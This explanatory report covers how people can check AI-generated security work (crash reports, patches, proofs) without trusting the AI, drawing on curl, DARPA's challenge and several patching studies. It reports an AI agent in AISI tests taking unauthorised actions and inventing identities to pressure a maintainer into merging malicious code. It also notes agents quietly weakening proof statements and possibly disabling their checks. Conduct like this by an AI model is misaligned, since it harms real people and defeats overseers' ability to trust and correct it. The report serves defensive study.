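# Checking defensive work by AI systems without trusting them

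## Why check the output instead of trusting the AI

AI systems now do a good deal of defensive work. They search software for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use), write patches to fix them, prove programs correct, help design chips and advise people on threats. Attackers can use the same abilities, and some AI systems may work against people while others defend them. Anyone who accepts a patch from an AI system therefore needs a reason to believe the patch is good. That reason can come from knowing about the system, such as how its developer trained it and how it behaved in tests, or from examining the patch itself.

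It is hard to know an AI system well enough to trust it. In late July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested several models in 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of the runs an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools on its own) took unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with its misuse filters switched off. In the worst case the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

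The episode is weak evidence about the models' intent. AISI's technical paper, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, and Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither model is commercially available in the configuration tested. The episode is better evidence that such behaviour is hard to predict. AISI's job is to test models, yet according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Someone who watched a dozen of the 122 runs, picked at random, would have had about a one in three chance of seeing nothing wrong. No test yet shows a user which kind of system a given defender is. Even a well-intentioned defender would need checking, since AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) demonstrates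 an attack that turns defensive agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against their own user.

### Treating the AI as an untrusted source

The alternative to trusting the AI is to accept its work only if it passes a check the AI cannot influence. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a collection of checking programs designed on this principle. AI agents produce all the code and proofs, and the design assumes that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective.

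In this report, an artifact is a finished piece of work that people can examine apart from its author, such as a patch, a proof, a chip layout or an input that crashes a program. The checker is the procedure, program or person that accepts or rejects the artifact. It judges the artifact against a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program or device must and must not do. Sometimes an answer is too hard to judge on its own, and its author has to add a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simple checker confirm the answer.

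A checker is sound if it never accepts a bad artifact, and complete if it accepts every good one. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Soundness matters more when the source may be hostile. An incomplete checker rejects some good patches, which costs money, but an unsound one can accept a bad patch, and a hostile author can search for one it will accept. A checker that catches 99 in 100 accidental mistakes gives far weaker protection against an author who can try thousands of variants on a private copy of the checker and submit the one that passes.

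Checking the output still requires some trust. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a check's result to be valid, and in a good design it is small and documented. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* lists the kernel of Isabelle/HOL (the small core of a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically), the verification tool Verus, several compilers and code generators, the parsers that read input files, the routines that print the verdict, and the human review of specifications. The list does not include the agents, the solvers they use or the certificates they submit. The paper does not cover attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

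An agent that can edit the tests or reword the specification can pass without doing the job, and keeping the check out of its reach takes extra work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, whose agents wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries in production use. People wrote the contracts, which state what each function must do, and the agents were not allowed to change them. Automatic gates rejected any change that weakened a claim, enlarged the trusted base or broke another module. For the work to be accepted, the whole package had to verify again against the unchanged contracts. The researchers conclude that a rule is effective only when a machine enforces it, but acknowledge that their gates stop only the kinds of cheating someone anticipated. The zero-trust design has a similar weakness, because some of its protective tools run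 under the agents' own operating-system account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Checking the output is worthwhile only if it takes less work than redoing the task, which is often the case. For example, a solver is a program that automatically decides whether any solution satisfies a set of logical constraints. Suppose there are two switches, *a* and *b*, and three constraints: at least one switch is on; if *a* is on, so is *b*; if *b* is on, so is *a*. The solver returns "satisfiable" and a solution in which both switches are on. Anyone can check that solution against the three constraints, regardless of how the solver found it.

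If we add a fourth constraint, that the two switches are never on together, the solver returns "no solution exists", and this time it has no solution to show. A sceptic can check that answer by trying all four combinations, but a hundred switches have more than 10^30 combinations, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. So the solver has to supply a proof, a chain of deductions from the constraints to a contradiction, which a small program can check line by line.

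Defenders ask solvers questions such as whether any input makes a program write outside its own memory. If the answer is "yes", the solver supplies the input, and defenders can check it by running the program. Defenders hope for a "no", but unless they require proof, a faulty or hostile solver can give that answer without any evidence.

A proof that the answer is "no" can be very long, but a short certificate can sometimes take its place. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) describes how to attach such a certificate to any computation, including one that ends in a hard "no". This requires an extra assumption, either an idealised random function or an unproven conjecture about which problems are hard for computers to solve, and anyone who relies on the certificate adds that assumption to the trusted base.

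### Where the idea comes from

People have long checked results without redoing the work. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the practice back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra describes a partial check on multiplication. For software, the theory begins with Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). They asked whether a program's answer on one particular input is right, rather than whether the program is correct in general. Their checker may make random choices and may run the program on other inputs. It must, with high probability, accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may either accept or reject.

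An abstract of a research grant on program checking, in the database Grantome, describes a program that decides whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. As with the solver, one answer is easier to check than the other. If the program returns "identical", it can show which label matches which. If it returns "different", the checker has to test it further. The checker secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and has the program decide whether the result matches the first network. If the networks really differ, a correct program is right every time. If they are identical, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the program can only guess, and its chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million.

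That work dealt with bugs. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) also dealt with malice, considering a computer that must run a program from an untrusted source. A cryptographic signature establishes who made the program, but Necula thought this weak because trusted people and the compilers they write also make errors, and trusted people sometimes act maliciously. In his scheme, the recipient publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions on each. Both parties use the program and the policy to compute a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the statement and sends the proof with the program. The recipient recomputes the statement, checks the proof against it, and can then run the program at full speed with no further safety checks. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, either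 validation fails or the altered program is still safe under the policy. The recipient has to trust the policy and the simple validation procedure, but not the producer.

Necula's small network traffic filters, handwritten in machine-level code, ran ten times faster than equivalents in the restricted language that operating systems used to keep filters safe. But someone had to produce the safety proofs, and Necula doubted that his method of finding them would scale to programs of realistic size.

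Certifying algorithms apply the same division of labour to ordinary computation. The program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* together with a witness *w*, which McConnell and colleagues also call a certificate. Here φ(*x*) means "*x* is a legitimate input", ψ(*x*, *y*) means "*y* is a correct output for *x*", and W(*x*, *y*, *w*) is the condition that the checker tests. For the witness to certify the output, φ(*x*) and W(*x*, *y*, *w*) must together imply ψ(*x*, *y*). McConnell and colleagues also require that the test be trivial to carry out and that the proof of the implication be simple enough for a user to see why the witness shows that the output is correct.

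Their standard example is whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. For "yes", the witness is such a colouring. For "no", it is a closed loop with an odd number of links, because alternating the colours around the loop leaves two linked points with the same colour. Here "no" is as easy to check as "yes", whereas with the hundred switches it was much harder. Finding a witness this good is, in the paper's words, "an art form that is still developing". Mehlhorn and his collaborator Näher made such witnesses a design principle of LEDA, a library of algorithms, after a bug turned up in one of its modules. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) went further and proved the checkers themselves correct, so that a checker accepts a witness exactly when it is valid.

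The labour of writing proofs held the approach back for decades, and AI has begun to remove it. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a developer of the CertiRocq compiler describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof that one stage of the compiler is correct, in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand. The developer guided the work but wrote none of the proof, and argues that a user of software made this way needs to trust only the specification and the proof checker. The developer also warns that models sometimes make a proof easier by weakening, without notice, the statement they are supposed to prove. The blog post *Automation and Validation* similarly argues that people are far more likely to have proved the wrong thing than to have encountered a bug in the proof assistant.

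Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, had already proposed a language model as the producer in Necula's scheme. In their version, a provider with large computing resources delivers code with a proof of a safety property, and a user with few resources checks the proof. They asked GPT-4 for a function that adds a file name to a folder path. The ordinary Python version accepted names such as "../../etc/passwd", which lead out of the folder to a sensitive file. The version in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, passed verification at the first attempt. However, the function requires its caller to supply a name free of dangerous patterns, so the guarantee holds only when the calling code meets that requirement, which has to be ensured separately. The test covered one task and one model, so it shows that the scheme can work but not how often it does.

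Two proposals from 2026 go beyond code. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, an agent submits a proposed action with a short certificate that the action complies with a fixed policy. A verifier can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing its private data. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues propose proof-carrying output, in which the AI returns an answer with a proof that the answer follows from the inputs under published rules. Before acting on the answer, the user records a commitment to the answer and proof on an append-only ledger. The team built working examples for computing tax, for the compliance of self-driving vehicles and for the transparency of recommendations. They say the method cannot check free-form prose, whether the inputs are authentic, or whether the specification is correct.

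### What a check can reach in each kind of work

Those limits affect some kinds of defensive work much more than others. An input that crashes a program gives a checker nearly everything needed to verify it. Advice about an adversary's plans is harder to check because it depends on facts outside the document and on a standard of good judgment that nobody has written down. The table sorts defensive outputs by how much a checker can determine, starting with the easiest to check.

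| Kind of output | Example | What a checker can confirm | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claims | An input that crashes a program; a solver's "satisfiable" | The input causes the crash; the solution meets the constraints | That the test copy matches the system in use; that the AI reported everything it found |
| Repairs | A patch for a vulnerability | The known attack fails and the program still passes its tests | That the underlying cause is gone; that the patch adds no new flaw, accidental or deliberate |
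| Universal claims | "No input makes this program misuse memory" | Every step of a proof, measured against the specification | The specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware |
| Physical objects | A chip; a vaccine | The design, against its specification; samples, by measurement and trial | That the product matches the design; that untested units behave like the samples; rare or late effects |
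| Urgent actions | Cutting a server off during an attack | That the action stays within limits fixed in advance and that people can reverse it | That the action was necessary, and better than waiting |
| Judgments | A threat assessment; attribution, meaning who carried out an attack; strategic advice | The cited facts, the sources and the arithmetic | The weighing of evidence, the choice of what to mention, the forecast |

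## Reproducing an AI's vulnerability reports

A vulnerability report can include a crashing input (also called a proof of vulnerability), data that makes a program fail in a way anyone can reproduce. Running the program on this input shows whether the flaw exists, but deciding whether the flaw matters takes longer. At curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, every claimed vulnerability starts with the tag "ASSESS". In *Scrutinize our assessments*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says the maintainers then either give it a severity or reclassify it as an ordinary bug.

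### From report to verdict

The reviewer first uses an isolated machine to build the exact version of the software named in the report. The build includes a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory and reports the error. The reviewer then runs the supplied input, often through a harness, a small program that feeds the input directly to one part of the software.

Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for a header sent by a web server and copies in whatever arrives. A 200-byte header overwrites 136 bytes of neighbouring memory. An ordinary build might keep running, or crash later in some unrelated place. The sanitizer puts forbidden zones around each reserved block and checks every access, so it stops the program at the first out-of-bounds write. Its report gives the type of error, the line of code and the chain of function calls that led there, and the reviewer compares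 these with the AI's claim. The reported line can be some distance from the actual mistake. For example, Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of flaws its Claude models found, and the title of one entry, on the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, names a file that belongs to the sanitizer. The mistake is further up the chain, in the FreeRDP code that made the call.

Next, the reviewer checks whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. A harness may call an internal function with a length that the rest of the program never allows, and the sanitizer reports a memory error that no outsider could cause. So the reviewer traces the data back to something an attacker controls, such as a file or a network message, and looks for earlier checks that would block it. The reviewer also checks whether the documentation already describes the behavior as a limitation. In May 2026 curl received a report, produced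 with Anthropic's Mythos model, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one. Three described documented limitations, and one was an ordinary bug.

The reviewer also has to remove duplicates, because one flaw can produce many crashing inputs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that one team's system submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The teams filtered out duplicates by comparing call chains, input fingerprints and sanitizer reports. These comparisons are quick but imprecise, because two inputs can reach the same flaw by different routes, and two different flaws can crash the program at the same line.

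The last step is to judge severity, which depends on what an attacker needs beforehand and what the attacker gains. A program can build and run the software and do most of the reading of sanitizer reports. Someone who knows the software and how people use it needs to judge reachability and severity and identify the harder duplicates.

### The test case is untrusted code

Stenberg asks people who report flaws to include a reproducer, ideally a self-contained script or program that the curl team can build and run. This saves the team work, but it means maintainers run a stranger's code. A hostile AI system could use a vulnerability report to get its code onto the computer of someone who can change widely used software. In AISI's July tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by pressuring its maintainer.

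The isolated machine should hold no passwords or signing keys and have no network connection, and the reviewer should discard the machine afterwards. An input file needs the same care as a script, because some memory errors let the file's author take control of the program that reads it.

A malicious reproducer can fake a crash, because a sanitizer's report is only text and a script can print a convincing one. The reviewer should get the source code from the project rather than from the report, install the sanitizer independently, and run the input with their own command. If the reproducer includes its own harness, the reviewer has to read it, because a harness that misuses the software can itself cause the crash.

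### Flaws that do not crash anything

Memory errors can be confirmed almost automatically because no program should write outside the memory it has reserved. A sanitizer can detect violations of that rule without knowing what the program is for. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic gave this as their reason for starting with memory errors when they described the company's search for flaws in February 2026. They noted that a program with a logic error, by contrast, keeps working.

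One flaw in Anthropic's list let the cryptographic library wolfSSL decrypt a message without verifying its authentication tag, the extra data that reveals tampering. Genuine messages still decrypted correctly, and nothing crashed. To test the claim, a reviewer alters one bit of an encrypted message and checks whether the library accepts it. This test is as mechanical as running a crashing input, but it proves a flaw only because the cipher's published standard requires the library to reject the altered message.

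Access control is harder to check because the rule is often specific to one product. If a user of a shared server can delete another team's work, that might be a serious flaw or a power that administrators are meant to have. The reviewer needs the project's own statement of who may do what, and many projects have never written one. Some rules can be built into a sanitizer. The DARPA competition included Java programs with flaws such as path traversal, in which an input leads the program to files it should not open. A sanitizer can watch for this if someone has first specified which files are off limits.

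People can agree that a program broke a rule and still disagree about whether it matters. A function in curl wrongly accepted certain security certificates for web addresses that began with a dot. The maintainers fixed the function in December 2025 but declined to call the bug a vulnerability, because such addresses do not work in the internet's naming system and an attacker would need privileged access to the victim's machine. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (its entries are called CVEs). MITRE did not agree with curl until late June 2026.

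An AI can also get the rule backwards. In November 2026 curl received a finding in which an AI reported correct behaviour as a flaw and proposed replacing it. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the change would have introduced the vulnerability the AI had reported.

Such flaws are common. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project had confirmed in 2026 by then, Stenberg attributes only 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. But most of the CVEs on Anthropic's public list are memory errors. The choice of software may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic also started with the flaws that were easiest to check, so its list is a poor guide to which kinds of flaw are most common.

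### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The totals for 2 November 2026 cover 680 projects to which it has reported flaws.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models proposed a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it after outside review | 1,862 |
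| Anthropic reported it without outside review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The firms reproduced each finding and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. This is good evidence that few of the findings that reach them are invented, but they had reviewed only one candidate in six. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a software security company, analysed the May figures, when the rate was 90.8%. Echo thought the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate might describe only the best candidates.

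"True positive" is also a broad term here, covering real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code an attacker cannot normally reach. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms may sometimes be wrong and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the findings reported to them.

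Anthropic sent 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these 3,225 may include false positives. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to duplicate others.

The curl project's experience shows how much the definition matters. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. The maintainers found that 41 (91%) described real problems, close to the rate on the dashboard. But they classed only five (11%) as vulnerabilities and the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but that the service labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The result may not apply to other software,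 since curl is unusually well tested and had recently raised its threshold for low-severity flaws.

### Proving later what was known earlier

Anthropic cannot publish the details of a flaw before a fix exists, because attackers would use them, so it publishes a hash instead. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string or to find a second document that produces the same string.

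For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic writes a document in a fixed format and publishes the document's SHA-3-512 hash. The document contains the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings given so far and a hash of the test case. Anthropic releases the document once the disclosure period ends, and anyone can then check that its hash matches the published one.

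Suppose Anthropic says in June that it knew of a flaw in January. If the June document matches a hash that an outsider saved in January, exactly the same document existed in January. Outsiders can also see how severe Claude first rated the flaw, even if an outside firm later changed its own rating. They need their own dated copy of the ledger because the commitment dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

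A matching hash doesn't show that the document is accurate. An organisation could commit to hundreds of guesses and reveal only the good ones. Anthropic's rules make that partly visible, because it promises never to remove a hash and marks withdrawn entries. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders never learn what the finding was. The ledger also leaves out most of what the models proposed. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates.

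### The flood of reports to curl

For several years curl paid for vulnerability reports, and more than 15% of them proved genuine. In 2025 the share dropped below 5%. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) classes about a fifth of submissions in the first half of that year as AI slop. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At one genuine report in twenty, that is at least 30 hours of work for every real vulnerability.

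Many of the bogus reports that Stenberg lists claimed memory errors, such as buffer overflows and memory freed twice. An input that crashed curl would have settled those claims in minutes, but the reporters left it to the maintainers to show that no such input existed. The curl team first tried other remedies. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, reports that Stenberg required reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Those he banned could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough.

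At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports. Its bounty programme had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, but Stenberg (2026) argued in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the money now encouraged people to submit made-up claims.

By April the slop had stopped being a problem. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 to 16%, although almost every report now involved AI and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Better AI models are a more likely cause than the end of payments, which may have helped but cannot explain why people from Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and more than twenty other projects reported the same trend in his informal poll.

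The maintainers now struggle with reports that are mostly competent. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that they were receiving more than one a day in May. In July they refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with support contracts. Since 26 October they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. He also says that AI models now combine curl's options in ways that no real application would and treat every resulting oddity as a vulnerability. Requiring a reproducer would have stopped many of the 2025 reports, but it does little against these because the odd behaviour is real and the reproducer works.

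### Crashing inputs as a condition for points

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge built the crash requirement into its rules. In the final, in summer 2025, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it under the harness provided (*PatchIsland*, 2026), so a written explanation alone earned no points for discovery.

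Zhang and colleagues report that a crashing input earned one or two points and a patch three to six. The organisers also cut a system's score on a task if too many of its submissions were wrong. The cut was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. The team Theori lost more than 16 points this way and finished third, 8.7 points behind a team it would otherwise have beaten. Second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million.

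The semifinal had required each system to find its own crashing input before it could score for a patch. The organisers dropped that rule for the final because it penalised systems that were good at fixing bugs but poor at finding them. Instead, they tested each patch against the crashing inputs of all seven teams.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 real flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* notes that three of those 11 patches came without a crashing input. The average cost per successful task was about $152.

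The 86% probably overstates how well such systems would find subtle flaws. Stenberg examined the flaws planted in curl and thought them straightforward. One copied a header of any length into a 64-byte space, and another was a crude error in an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl". He did not look closely at the other projects. The crash requirement also limited what the competition could measure, and the organisers left five projects out of the scoring because those projects had no harness.

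### What a reproduced crash does not show

A crash is weak evidence of severity. Help Net Security compared Mythos's ratings with those of independent scorers and maintainers for 27 published flaws. The ratings differed in 14 cases, and Mythos had rated the flaw too high in 13 of them. Only one of the eight flaws it called critical kept that rating. Mythos gave its top rating to a flaw in Temporal, a system for running business processes, that seemed to let an attacker control other users' work. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need to have a privileged internal credential. That requirement depends on how people deploy the software and is hard to find in the source code.

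Reproducing a crash does not establish whether an attacker can use it to take control of the machine. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee using the company's scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, with a complete environment for reproducing it, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours. An attacker could in principle use the flaw to run code on a victim's computer, but would have to receive an upload of about 135 kilobytes from the victim, know the victim's type of processor, predict a memory layout that varies between systems, and fit the malicious code into about 23 bytes. Stenberg expects most attempts to cause only a crash, and the project rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical.

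Such estimates also depend on who is attacking. Anthropic tested its models Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, giving each model five attempts per flaw, each starting from a known crash. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack in two of its 250 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 181. A reviewer who fails to exploit a crash therefore cannot assume that a more capable attacker would fail too. Anthropic ran the test itself and had removed Firefox's sandbox and other defences, so the figures do not measure how often either model could attack a real browser.

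Reproducing a crash also doesn't show whether the AI has found a worse flaw. An AI could report 45 real but minor bugs and withhold a serious one, and all 45 would still reproduce.

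## Testing an AI-written patch

One crashing input proves that a flaw exists, but a patch has to work for every input the program will receive. It must remove the cause of the flaw, keep all the behaviour that users want, and add nothing harmful. Running the old attack against the patched program is quick, but it tests only one input. Reviewers therefore use a series of checks, though a bad patch can pass most of them.

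### Two patches for one PHP bug

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two patches for a bug in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. PHP's range() function returns a list of values between two endpoints. To decide whether to treat the endpoints as text, the function did arithmetic on internal codes for their types, which gave the wrong answer for some endpoints of different types. Given range(9.9, []), where the second endpoint is an empty list, the function tried to read the list as text and crashed.

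PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. The other patch keeps the sum and, just before the point where PHP crashed, raises an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass every test that PHP already had. But PHP should accept range(9.9, '0'), convert the '0' to a number and return a list of numbers. The maintainers' patch does this, while the other patch raises an error. The maintainers wrote the test that exposes this difference when they wrote their fix.

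### What each check can miss

The reviewer first builds the patched program with a sanitizer and replays the crashing input. Le and colleagues replay it ten times, because some flaws depend on timing and crash the program only occasionally. This check misses patches that block the reported crash but leave its cause in place. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked, and the part of mruby that runs the program then read an ordinary value as an array. An AI agent added a check where the crash occurred, but other routines that read arguments had no such check and still failed. The new check also let through calls whose first argument really was an array,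 and the program then silently used the wrong arguments. The mruby developers had instead corrected the compiler.

Variants of the crashing input catch many of these patches. Testers usually make them by fuzzing, which is running a program on very many generated inputs to provoke failures. Shen and colleagues used a fuzzer that follows the path of the original crash part of the way and then departs from it. In ten minutes it found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing. In the chemistry library rdkit, a patch by OpenAI's coding agent Codex enlarged one block of memory just before the point where that block overflowed, but the variants carried the same bad values into other blocks. However, a patch that makes the program reject all input would also pass this check.

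The project's own tests should catch a patch that drastic. But the maintainers wrote those tests before anyone knew about the flaw, so the tests may never run the code that the patch changes. In the study by Le and colleagues, about 95% to 97% of each model's patches passed the existing tests, so the tests did little to separate good patches from bad ones.

The maintainers' tests for the true fix are much better at this, as in the PHP case, but they exist only after someone has fixed the flaw. Researchers can use them to grade AI systems on old bugs, but for a new bug, a maintainer would have to write the test, preferably before seeing the AI's patch. Such tests can also be too narrow. The second PHP patch closes the hole, and a maintainer might accept it in an emergency.

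In differential testing, the reviewer runs the old and the patched program on inputs that never crashed the old one and looks for differences, so no correct fix is needed for comparison. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. OpenSC looked up a name to get a number, then used that number as a position in a table without checking that the table was long enough. The correct patch adds that check. A faulty patch adds it too but reverses the test of whether the lookup succeeded, so it rejects every name that OpenSC recognises. This patch stops the attack because it rejects the malicious name along with all the valid ones, and it still passes the project's tests. Running both programs on a single valid name exposes the fault, because the old program creates a file for that name and the patched one does not.

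Sarker and Lahiri's method raised the share of such patches caught from 6% to 64%. A version in which a language model proposes the revealing inputs reached 79%, though the model sometimes supplies spurious evidence. A reviewer can check each proposed input by running both programs on it. The method also flags changes that developers intended, so a person still has to decide whether a difference is a fault. In another OpenSC fix, for example, the old program continued after a certain error, while the corrected program stopped and reported it.

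The reviewer can also fuzz the patched program again, which may reveal new crashes, including any that the patch introduced. However, fuzzing reveals little about whether the program produces correct results. In 2025 Meta released AutoPatchBench, a test set of flaws found by fuzzing. Security experts reviewed 44 AI-written patches that had survived ten minutes of renewed fuzzing and judged only five correct. Comparing the patched program's internal state with that of a correctly fixed version eliminated 32 of the 39 bad patches. The patches came from Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model than today's, using a simple tool that could change only one function. Better models write better patches, but ten minutes of fuzzing is still no stricter a test.

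Finally, someone reads the change to check whether it removes the dangerous operation or only blocks one way of reaching it. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, that let user input reach a component that executes expressions. The models often filtered out certain characters before the input reached the component. A correct fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so the input is safe whichever characters it contains. But reading is slow, and a reversed condition like the one in OpenSC is easy to overlook. Anthropic advised 1Password that verification should rest on running the code rather than inspecting it, with experts as the final reviewers for now.

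### How often AI patches succeed

The measured success rate of AI patches depends heavily on which of these checks researchers use. Le and colleagues tested models on 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. Patches from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tried, stopped 90.2% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests for only 60.7% of the bugs. A third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. The older Sonnet 4.0 scored lower on both measures, at 77.7% and 43.8%.

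Shen and colleagues released PatchBench, a set of 213 patching tasks in C and C++, in September 2026. They chose flaws whose correct fix lies outside the chain of function calls in the crash report, so an agent that patches where the program crashed will usually patch the wrong place. To succeed, a patch must stop every crashing variant, produce the same output as a correct fix on harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests. Across 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% succeeded. For the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task increased its success rate by only about two percentage points. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved.

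1Password's study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities that needed changes in several places. One was "Copy Fail", which lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. The models made 6,480 attempts, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked for the existing fix. They counted a patch as successful if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the application's behaviour. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26% succeeded. Another 20.1% fixed the vulnerability but changed something unrelated, and 53.9% left it unfixed, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability did so in a fragile way, as in the Spring AI example.

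| Study | Flaws tested | What counted as success | Stopped the crash | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, Opus 4.7 | 112 past bugs in three groups of languages | Passing the tests that maintainers added with their own fix | 90% | 61% |
| Shen and colleagues, best of 11 agents | 213 C and C++ tasks with the cause away from the crash | Stopping all variants, matching a correct fix on harmless inputs, passing the project's tests | 97% | 59% |
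| 1Password, two models | Six recent flaws with complex fixes | Closing every known route of attack without wrongly changing behaviour | Not comparable | 26% |
| Meta, several models of 2025 | 113 flaws confined to one function | Surviving fuzzing and matching the internal state of a correct fix | About 60% | 5–11% |

The 61% and 59% measure different things. One is based on the maintainers' tests, which a secure patch can fail, whereas the PatchBench figure excludes patches that leave a variant of the attack working. The 26% is a poor estimate for ordinary bugs because it comes from six flaws chosen for their difficulty, and results varied widely among them. In both studies that report crash rates for recent models, though, many bad patches would have passed a test that only replayed the crashing input.

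The FLAWED study also varied the guidance given to the models. With vetted, correct guidance about the flaw and its fix, 31% of patches were clean, but the share fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix. So a confident but mistaken bug report can hurt more than a good one helps, which matters when another AI wrote the report. Press accounts give higher success rates. CyberScoop reported 47% overall, which is close to the total if fixes that changed behaviour also count. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gave 65% with good guidance, perhaps on the same wider definition. flyingpenguin's critical blog post, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, objects that, by the paper's own account, the grading system missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If so, the true share of clean patches may be lower than 26%.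 1Password has published its patches, so others can regrade them.

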